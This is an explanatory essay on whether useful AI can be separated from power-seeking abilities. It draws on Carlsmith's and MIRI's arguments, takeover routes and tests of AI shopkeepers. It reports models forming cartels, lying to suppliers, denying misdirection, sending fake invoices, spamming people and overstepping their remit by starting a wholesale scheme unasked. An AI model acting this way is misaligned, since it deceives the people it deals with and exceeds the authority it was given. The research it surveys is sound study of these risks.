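# Can economically useful AI be built without the abilities needed to seek power?

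## The claim that useful abilities and power-seeking abilities are the same

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether a system can be economically useful without being able to seek power. Power here means whatever helps agents achieve many different goals, such as money, computing resources, access, influence and control over others. A system seeks power when it acts to gain or keep such things in ways its designers did not intend. Many arguments for catastrophic risk assume that ordinary work and gaining power require the same abilities, such as planning, persuasion, writing code and understanding how people and institutions behave. If so, a system good enough to run a company is also able to take it over. Others argue that these abilities only partly overlap, and that specialised or less agentic systems could do much of the valuable work.

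Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build powerful planning systems at an affordable price; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power; (5) their efforts will together disempower humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six are true at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later. Whether useful abilities can be separated from power-seeking ones matters mostly for the second premise. If systems without the dangerous properties were just as valuable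 to buyers, they would have much less reason to pay for the dangerous ones.

### Power, capability, planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith defines power roughly as anything that many agents with different aims would find helpful in a given environment. Power is almost always useful by this definition, so he expects agents with very different goals to have some reason to want it. He also suggests thinking of power as having many options, since an agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers.

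OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team any reward for touching the objects. Both teams still learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith cautions that it isn't clear how much planning the players did, and that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour. But the example shows how a goal can make resources worth having as a means, because controlling the blocks and ramps helped the hiders stay hidden and the seekers find them. He contrasts it with an imaginary system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. That failure could hurt many people, but it isn't power-seeking, because the system doesn't try to acquire more computing resources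 or to stop people from taking the grid away from it.

The systems that worry Carlsmith have three properties together. One is advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks which, done at that level, bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. A system can meet this condition without being good at everything. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has an overlapping list that focuses more on harm. It counts as dangerous those capabilities that raise the potential for mass harm through deception, weapons development, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness (a system's grasp of its own circumstances) and self-proliferation.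 Research and engineering, which probably have the clearest commercial value of the abilities on Carlsmith's list, are not named in the survey's list, but weapons development and AI development are branches of both. This is an early sign that it may be hard to separate the dangerous parts of a useful skill from the rest.

Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A clear example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, also plans in this sense, because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves, but thermostats and forest fires do not. Carlsmith could not tell whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, represents the long-term consequences of its actions, or whether the language model GPT-3 does anything like planning when it produces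 text. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is an agentic planner only if it chooses its words because of what they would bring about.

A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power, and if it uses that model in its plans. Carlsmith's test is whether the system could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as people can. AlphaGo fails because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thought the self-driving cars of 2021 also failed, which combined a route map with short-term predictions of traffic.

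These examples are now old. In a February 2025 essay from his series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already met many of the planning and motivation conditions for power-seeking.

### Three reasons to expect such systems

Developers may not need to build systems with all three properties. Carlsmith notes that translating languages or classifying proteins seems to require neither planning nor strategic awareness, that specialisation is useful in many workplaces, and that the risk gives developers a reason to avoid building systems with all three. But he also gives three reasons to expect that people will build these dangerous systems anyway.

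His main reason is usefulness. Designing and selling a product, running a series of experiments and winning an election all take place in complicated, unfamiliar environments that allow little trial and error. Choosing actions using a model of their consequences is a powerful way to cope with such environments, and a system that can't do it will be severely limited. Strategic awareness helps for similar reasons. A system that negotiates with a supplier has to understand what the supplier wants, who can make decisions and what money can buy. Even a system that only answers questions may do better if it plans which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

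Current training techniques are another reason useful AI may have the abilities needed to seek power. Even if a task requires no planning, the cheapest way to automate it might be to train one general system that learns new tasks from very little data, then tune it for that task. Where data are scarce, this may be the only practical way. It is also hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation when training it on huge collections of internet text, since people write constantly about money, computers, institutions and AI.

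Finally, the properties may arise as by-products. Optimising a system very hard to predict text might produce internal planning that nobody intended and nobody can detect. A system given one fact may infer another that its developers meant to withhold. Separate components may also combine into something that behaves like an agent.

Carlsmith counts all three reasons as "incentives", which makes the difference between them easy to miss. In his example, if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. Only the argument from usefulness implies that the customer wants the dangerous property. The other two reasons concern what the product is made from and how it is made, and better methods could in principle remove them.

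That is why he attaches importance to usefulness. If systems with the three properties turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people want done, he writes, this would be "a substantial source of comfort". He is also unsure of his strongest reason for expecting them to be, because he thinks claims of the form "humans do this task with that ability, so an AI will need the ability too" have a poor record. Before self-driving cars existed, one might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the cars of 2021 had very little. The comfort would still be incomplete, because general training might remain the cheap way to build even systems that have no use for strategic awareness.

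When Carlsmith wrote, few measurements supported arguments of this kind. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined the literature and interviewed six AI researchers who work on existential risk. She found the conceptual case for power-seeking strong but the empirical evidence limited, with no public example then of an AI system seeking power against its designers' intentions. She also pointed out that AI systems in 2023 might lack a precondition for power-seeking, such as sufficient general capability or consistent pursuit of goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI systems have since become more autonomous, general and intelligent, and that frontier systems have been involved in crimes such as automated cyberattacks.

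### How far the sameness goes

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect that useful and dangerous abilities will tend to arrive together. A stronger claim is that they are the same abilities. *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds that the algorithms that best solve the problems people care about will readily generalise to problems people would prefer an AI not to solve. His example is that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every way of driving red cars also works on blue ones.

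The illustration is persuasive about cars because paint has nothing to do with driving, but it is less persuasive about tasks that differ in substance. Being able to drive a red car does not enable anyone to fly a helicopter, even though both involve steering, attention and a sense of speed. A general argument can't settle how much skill any two abilities share. Repairing and attacking the same piece of software could well take nearly all the same skills, while chemistry and flattery could well have few in common.

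Carlsmith himself gives the best-known example against this claim. He describes a system skilled at one specific kind of scientific research but not at hacking, social persuasion, investing or military strategy. He writes that it "seems much less dangerous" than a generalist, and that it seems about as useful for curing cancer. This system still plans and has strategic awareness, but it lacks the range of skills needed to carry out a plan to gain power. Carlsmith grants that general systems have some advantages and that some specialised ones could be very dangerous. In his 2025 essay he went further, calling it likely that people can get "a large amount of useful cognitive labor" from systems that lack the relevant planning, strategic awareness or long-term goals.

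*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes limiting how autonomous, general or intelligent a system is, and treats such limits as a current research priority. It points out that much everyday use, such as looking up facts, summarising and brainstorming, does not require the most intelligent system available. This is surely true if use is measured by the number of requests, but less clear if it is measured by their value, since a single successful drug programme may be worth more than a very large number of summaries.

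MIRI makes two objections to proposals to use AI only for some safe task. The first is that the task often requires powerful and dangerous cognition. The second, which MIRI thinks applies more often, is that sticking to the safe task does nothing to stop another developer from building a dangerous system some months later. Only the first objection is about abilities. The second sets a higher standard, under which a system is useful only if it can prevent everyone else from causing a disaster. A harmless system that cured cancer would fail that standard, even though it would be extremely useful as measured by what customers would pay for. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether safe systems can be useful comes from these two meanings of "useful", and Carlsmith's premise about incentives concerns only the economic one.

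### Never formed, removed or withheld

"Separating" a dangerous ability from a useful one can mean preventing the dangerous ability from forming, for instance by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. It can also mean removing the ability, by changing the trained model so that it loses the knowledge or skill. Or it can mean withholding the ability, by leaving it in the model but using refusals, filters or access rules to keep users from reaching it. Capability means what a system can do if it tries, or if someone makes it try. A withheld ability is therefore still a capability, and only prevention and removal separate the two abilities in the sense that matters to Carlsmith's argument.

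*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) shows the practical difference between a system that is restricted from causing serious harm and one that is unable to cause it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In one of the paper's sample arguments, the system could cause serious harm but is restricted from doing so, and the developer must also promise that nobody will modify it to unlock the harmful capabilities or steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In another, the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, so the developer needs to make neither promise. The paper puts trained refusals in the second group, which seems wrong, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a thief could retrain it to comply.

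Preventing a model from gaining an ability and removing one it already has are also matters of degree. Someone with enough computing power, data and money can teach almost any model almost anything, so the sensible measure is how much of these it would take to give the model the ability.

Preventing a model from developing a harmful ability can also keep it from developing useful skills. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes removing harmful knowledge from training data as promising, perhaps more so for preventing complex behaviour, such as helping with weapons, than simple behaviour, such as producing offensive text. It gives coding as an example of the trade-off, since the same skill is useful to both legitimate users and attackers.

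### When removing one ability is enough

How many dangerous abilities a developer must remove depends on whether a system needs all of them to gain power or just one. Suppose an AI system could steal money from its owner only by breaking into the payment system, moving the money somewhere it could spend it, and escaping notice in the meantime. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent the theft. Now suppose a system could obtain more computing resources by hacking into servers, by talking an employee into granting access, or by earning money and renting machines. The developer would have to remove all three abilities, because any one of them would be enough.

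Imperfect methods of removing abilities are much better at preventing the theft than at keeping the AI from getting computing resources. If each attempt to remove an ability succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the theft remains possible only when all three attempts fail, which happens once in a thousand cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The AI can still get the computing resources when any one of the three attempts fails, which happens about 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, but the direction of the difference doesn't depend on that.

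Most realistic cases mix the two patterns: there are several routes, and each needs several abilities. MIRI gives a list of this shape when it describes what would make a system lethally dangerous. In shortened form, a system qualifies if it can do any of the following:

- build nanotechnology, with permission to do so;
- build nanotechnology, break onto the internet and pay a person to assemble the parts;
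- break onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks;
- treat people as machinery to manipulate, given any two-way channel to them;
- improve itself until it can take the second or the fourth of these routes.

The list is useful even if one doubts the nanotechnology. A developer who removed the ability to hack would block two of the five routes, because both depend on it. Manipulation and the authorised project would remain open. Self-improvement is harder to deal with, since it could restore whatever the developer had removed. To block every route, a developer would have to find a set of abilities to remove that includes at least one from each, and then check whether paying customers need any of them.

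*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) finds that a single narrow capability can have large consequences if it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision. It also finds that several moderate abilities can support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. A developer therefore can't judge how dangerous a system is from its best test score, or conclude that the system is safe because no single score is high.

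The number of routes to power is also in dispute. In a July 2024 post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observed that the classic arguments assume an AI could take over the world very easily and in a wide variety of ways. He was writing about motives, and his point was that an AI that objects to lying or killing could probably still find a path that avoids what it objects to. The same assumption also weakens the case for removing abilities, because closing one path out of hundreds achieves very little. Removing an ability matters much more if the system is weaker and has only a handful of difficult paths.

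Planning and strategic awareness are especially important to this claim. Carlsmith's 2025 essay lists what an AI needs to seek power in the standard way, including the capacity to plan, enough coherence to carry out a plan, and a search that includes power-seeking options. He notes that developers could intervene on any of these. A developer who could remove planning would not have to remove hacking, persuasion and every other relevant skill separately. But his argument from usefulness is strongest for planning. An AI specialised for cancer research keeps that ability and lacks only skills the job doesn't require, so it is safe only if the missing skills block every route to power. Removing planning also doesn't prevent human misuse. The experts' definition in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes mass harm by malicious users, and a criminal who directs a hacking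 system can supply the plan himself.

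## An AI that runs a shop, and what ordinary jobs share with gaining power

Running a small shop requires many of the abilities that people worry about in a power-seeking AI. A shopkeeper has to plan months ahead, bargain with suppliers, watch competitors and make a small amount of money grow. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has had language models do this work since early 2025, first in simulation and later in real offices and a real store.

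### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them, orders stock and tracks the money, and it directs a second AI agent that does physical jobs such as filling the machine and collecting cash. Another model, GPT-4o, writes the suppliers' replies. It also estimates each product's normal price, its normal sales, and how sharply sales fall when the price goes up. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. A run lasts 2,000 messages, but ends early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

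Each of these tasks is easy, but doing all of them for months without losing track is hard, and the models of early 2025 were bad at it. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907, while four of the nine models ended on average with less than the $500 they started with. One person with no preparation tried the same task for five hours and reached $844. Even Sonnet's results varied enormously. In its shortest run, it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When it was still charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so lack of memory probably doesn't explain them.

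Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores models only on the money they have in the bank at the end. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or promise one thing and deliver another. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average of $15,515, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The newest results, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), are $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for xAI's Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

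The right benchmark for those sums is a strong human strategy, rather than the novice's $844, which they far exceed. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that such a strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's balance.

Backlund and Petersson describe acquiring capital and managing resources as dual-use abilities, because many valuable applications need them and so do many scenarios in which AI does harm. They also recognise that developers who train for a high score on their test may strengthen the ability it measures. Developers now have many such tests to train for, including *AutoVend* (2026) and the benchmarks it lists for online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket.

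### Real customers and real money

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office chat system. The shop lost money in the first phase, which lasted about a month. Claude could bargain, but its customers were better at it, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. According to Anthropic, Claude also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

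For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and added an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve strategies. The shop became profitable and weeks with negative margins largely stopped, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. A similar kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* did much worse. Its AI started with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

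Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent built on Claude. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the shop at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000, a corporate credit card and the job of managing two human employees. Money and control over others are both forms of power, and the owners handed them over because the job requires them.

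Making money without an established business is harder. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300, an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it never did, and the company voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Almost every agent chose to sleep through most of the experiment. Three days is a short time to start a business, so the result is weak evidence of how these models would run an existing one. But it does suggest that a model can score well in simulation and still have very little ability to get money from people who have no reason to pay.

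### Rivals, cartels and false quotes

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each model on its own balance, so each has to predict what the others will do.

A dispute over drinks shows the kind of reasoning that running a shop can involve. In games whose results Andon Labs released in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 that none of them sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification for breaking the agreement, as Inc. Russia reports. Sol had to predict how its rivals would respond to an offer, plan two moves ahead and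 try to use a third party's authority against a competitor.

Opus 5 did more of this than the others. It proposed or joined cartels in all six games and broke 11 agreements, against two for Sol and one for Kimi. TechFeed reports that after Opus dropped one agreement with Kimi, it said nothing for a week while both of Kimi's rivals undercut Kimi's prices. Opus also started a wholesale business unasked. It offered competitors discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It planned to install a second machine, although its job was to run one. Making a profit isn't power-seeking in these tests, because the models were told to do it. The wholesale scheme and the second machine come closer, since both would have extended Opus's control beyond the business it was given.

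Other Claude models behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 planning to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it sent rivals to expensive suppliers and months later denied it. Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it was also ordering from competitors. Claude World reports that the lie got it a 40 percent price cut. In Andon's September 2026 tests Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus made up price histories, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok adopted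 a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

It is less clear that the job requires dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier versions and earned less, though it still joined some cartels. But Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited Arena results in which GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and refused refunds. When each model ran a machine alone, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524. Honest dealing can evidently win, but these few comparisons don't show how much it reduces earnings, if at all.

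Good conduct doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to deceive. A model that can write a truthful email asking for a lower price can also write a false one, because the two may differ by only one invented number.

The models also identified the setting as a simulation, and Andon's researchers treat the results as individual observations, not a sound basis for ranking models by honesty. On the simulation problem, Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, responds that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that models can. His response concerns how models will behave outside the test. The test shows that they can form such plans either way, but fooling a simulated supplier is weak evidence that a model could fool a wary person. Persuasion experiments with human subjects test that ability much more directly.

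### Which dangerous abilities the shops used

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, is an early proposal for testing models for dangerous abilities. According to the paper, current ways of building general-purpose systems tend to produce beneficial capabilities together with harmful ones, such as offensive hacking and strong manipulation skills. The 2026 expert survey's list of dangerous capabilities includes both of these and several others. The table compares that list, plus Carlsmith's condition of planning, with what the models did in the shops.

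| Ability | Use in the shops |
|---|---|
| Planning | Constant: stock, cash and deliveries over a year |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Constant: bargaining with suppliers, offers and threats to rivals |
| Deception | Frequent: false quotes, secret price cuts, denials |
| Political strategy | Some: cartels, truces, appeals to management |
| Situational awareness | Some: models recognised the simulation |
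| Hacking, weapons development, AI development | None reported |
| Self-proliferation | None reported, although the money could rent computers |

The entries are based on what the models wrote and did, because a bank balance can't show which ability earned the money. *AutoVend* likewise notes that final outcomes in business benchmarks in general reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

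Shopkeeping therefore uses most of the social abilities on the list and none of the technical ones. In principle, someone could build an AI shopkeeper with no knowledge of hacking or weapons. But the models in these tests are general systems that weren't trained only to keep shop and can also write code. One would expect these extra abilities from Carlsmith's argument about the cheapest way to automate a task.

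### The skills of a chief executive

A vending machine is only one small business. We can ask the same question about other jobs using O*NET, the US government's occupational database. Its analysts rate every occupation twice on each of 35 skills.

Importance, on a scale from 1 to 5, measures how much a skill matters to a job. Level, on a scale up to 7, measures how much of the skill the job requires. A job can rate high on one and low on the other. In O*NET's questionnaire, taking a customer's order is an example of a low level of active listening, and judging a complex legal dispute is an example of a high level. Listening could be very important in both jobs.

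Chief executives make a useful test case, since few ordinary jobs bring as much money, influence and control over others. These are averages across eight raters:

| Skill | Importance (1–5) | Level (up to 7) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complex problem solving | 4.38 | 4.88 |
| Coordination with others | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| Negotiation | 4.13 | 4.75 |
| Social perceptiveness | 4.13 | 4.25 |
| Persuasion | 4.00 | 4.75 |
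| Monitoring of performance | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| Programming | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Average of all 35 skills | 3.19 | 3.36 |

Persuasion, negotiation and complex problem solving all score at least 4 on the importance scale, which means "very important", and programming scores below "somewhat important". The small differences among the top skills mean little, since the standard error for persuasion's importance is 0.19.

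Programming scores low for executives because they can pay other people to do it. An AI with a budget and authority over staff could make up for missing skills in the same way. Removing its ability to program would therefore close fewer routes to power than it first appears, at least as long as the people or other systems it hires don't notice what the work is for.

Any count of how many jobs need these skills depends heavily on what counts as needing one. The four that matter most here are persuasion, negotiation, complex problem solving and programming. Chief executives need three of them if the test is an importance of at least 4, but none if it is a level of at least 5. A count for the whole economy would also have to weight jobs by pay, because there are few chief executives but a company might pay a great deal for a system that could replace one. By contrast, Carlsmith expects work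 such as translation to need neither planning nor strategic awareness.

### Human skills may not be what an AI needs

The ratings describe how people do a job, so Carlsmith's warning about arguments from human methods applies to them. Executives rely on persuasion, but this doesn't show that an AI would need it to do the same work.

Andon Labs reports that the top models in the vending tests get low prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. A human buyer with little time might have to bargain with the first few wholesalers, but an AI that can write to a hundred may be able to take the lowest offer without bargaining. If so, an AI that was poor at persuasion could still keep the shop profitable by searching more widely.

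The ratings can also understate what an AI will need. An AI executive might program every day in a job where its human predecessor never did, because writing a program is often the quickest way for an AI to analyse accounts or keep track of stock. The ratings are therefore most useful as a list of abilities to test, by removing one at a time and seeing whether the AI does the job worse.

Some abilities will be harder to replace than others. A shop can avoid much of its bargaining, but it has to order stock before it runs out and keep enough cash for next week's fees. Any system that does this by itself for a year has to plan in some form. Backlund and Petersson's early results support this. The models could do each separate task, but they failed when they lost track of their own operations.

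### Ordinary skill and the skill to take power

Even where a job and a bid for power use the same ability, they may need very different amounts of it. Suppose taking power requires more skill at negotiation than a job does. A system with a skill level between the two could do the job without being able to take power, at least through negotiation. Its developer would then not have to remove the ability altogether.

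There is good reason to expect such a gap, because a shopkeeper mostly deals with suppliers who want to sell and customers who want to buy, while an AI trying to take power would face people with strong reasons to refuse, call for help and look for tricks. Getting 40 percent off a box of crisps is much easier than persuading a bank's security staff to open an account they have orders to keep closed. The tests also suggest that current models are much worse at running a shop than the best human shopkeepers, and even further from the level that taking power would require.

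The gap may be narrower than these comparisons suggest. Software can run in many copies at once, so a thousand copies of a mediocre negotiator can approach a thousand people and need only one to agree. No one knows where *p* lies, either, so a developer couldn't tell how close a system had come to it.

A more serious problem is that *j*, the level a job needs, can rise as rivals improve, because competition rewards sellers for being better than their rivals. In the September 2026 Arena, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 finished near $8,000. A shop owner choosing among them would have a clear reason to pick GPT-6 Sol. In the single-player test, the straight line Andon Labs fits to the record scores rises by about $822 a month. At that pace, the record would reach the estimated $63,000 for a strong human strategy in just under five years, though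 nobody knows whether the pace will hold.

This pressure has limits. A vending machine has a fixed number of slots and a limited number of passers-by, so past some point more skill sells no more drinks. Developers don't always raise the score either. Opus 5.5, for example, earned less than Opus 5. The pressure also depends heavily on whether the work has a fixed standard. Once a translation of a washing-machine manual is accurate and readable, the buyer gains little from a more capable translator. Negotiation, persuasion and predicting what rivals will do have no such standard, because each side does better by outdoing the other. A developer could probably sell a translation system for years without improving it, but a negotiating system that never improved would lose customers as soon as their suppliers bought a better one.

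## The general factor in language model test scores

The AI shopkeepers in Andon Labs' tests were general systems that could also write code. Comparing many models can show whether skills like running a shop and writing code tend to occur together. Developers and outside testers have scored hundreds of language models on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring rules. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, accounts for much of the difference in their scores.

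If one underlying ability produced all the scores, a developer could hardly build a good AI accountant without also building a good hacker. But a general factor can also arise among unrelated skills, and the statistics alone can't show which is the case.

### From a table of scores to one component

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Tests use different scales, so researchers standardise each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation between two tests is then the average product of the models' standardised scores on them. It is close to 1 if the models that do well on one test also do well on the other, around 0 if the results are unrelated, and negative if the models that do well on one tend to do worse on the other. Calculating this for every pair of K tests gives a table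 with K rows and K columns, called the correlation matrix.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the standardised scores. The first principal component uses the weights that spread the models out the most, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. (Without that limit, doubling every weight would always increase the spread.) Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K, and the first component's share of the total is its variance divided by K. When all the weights are positive and similar, the component is close to a plain average of the scores.

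The share is easy to work out if every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, r. Each test then gets a weight of 1/√K, and the component's variance is 1/K times the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix. The matrix has K ones on its diagonal and K(K − 1) entries equal to r, so the variance is 1 + (K − 1)r. Dividing by K gives:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.90, the first component explains (1 + 3 × 0.90)/4 of the variance in scores, or about 92 percent. If they correlate at 0.43, it explains about 57 percent. Even if the tests are unrelated, it explains 25 percent, because the four components split the variance equally.

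*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports real figures to compare with these, from four tests covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90 and the first component had a share of 92 percent, as the formula predicts. Among models released from September 2024 on, the average correlation was 0.43 and the share was 64 percent, while the formula predicts 57. This gap arises when some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others. The first component can give more weight to the tests that correlate most strongly, so its share is always at least as large as the formula predicts from the average correlation.

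Krakauer takes the fall from 92 to 64 percent as a sign that developers had begun to specialise. But his last period contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to test the idea statistically. According to *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), n models can reveal at most n − 1 dimensions of ability, just as two points always lie on a single line. With four models, at most three components share the variance, so the first will look large whatever the data. Random scores for four models on four tests would typically give the first component around 60 percent. The previous period, with seven models and a share of 80 percent, is somewhat better evidence of a decline.

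### Results from larger collections

Other studies have used many more models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) had the largest sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. Krakauer also pooled the 19 models in his collection that had scores on the same five tests.

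| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For comparison, Krakauer puts the usual share in human intelligence testing at 40 to 60 percent.

The shares in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ and because a small set of tests gives a larger share than a big one at the same correlation. The 66 percent figure comes from Krakauer's account of the 591-model study. Zhu gives the average correlation between that study's twelve tests as 0.73, which by the formula implies that the first principal component accounts for at least 75 percent of the variance. The lower figure presumably comes from the factor model that Ilić and Gignac fitted, since factor models are designed to separate what the tests have in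 common from what is specific to each.

Zhu's study is the most relevant to whether useful AI needs dangerous abilities, because four of its twelve tests stand in for paid work, such as professional tasks and multi-step tool use. Under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, these four tests did not form a factor of their own, as they should have if commercial skill were separate from general test-taking. A plain average of a model's other scores explained 77 percent of the variance on a held-out work test, and using three factors instead raised this only to 81 percent. The three factors predicted worse than the average when Zhu used methods based on decision trees.

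The research organisation Epoch AI uses the general factor in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score and gives more weight to the most informative ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. The index is therefore a poor guide to the narrow systems that some people propose as safer alternatives.

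Epoch AI also checked how much subject matter affects the way benchmarks rank models, sorting its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. Models' ranking in mathematics therefore predicts their ranking in coding nearly as well as another coding test would. However, some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and wide gaps between release dates push these correlations up.

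Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors exist besides the general one. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors among 29 models, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, describe a small set of skill-like factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tests, and Zhu puts the number of these factors at eight. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, needed only two dimensions to describe 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers decide which factors to keep. A common strict rule keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all those that appear in random data of the same size, and both Zhu and Haznitrama's team found only one factor under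 that rule.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two possible reasons why a single dimension explains so much of the variation in scores. In what it calls the deep world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models with many skills and developers pay to improve them all.

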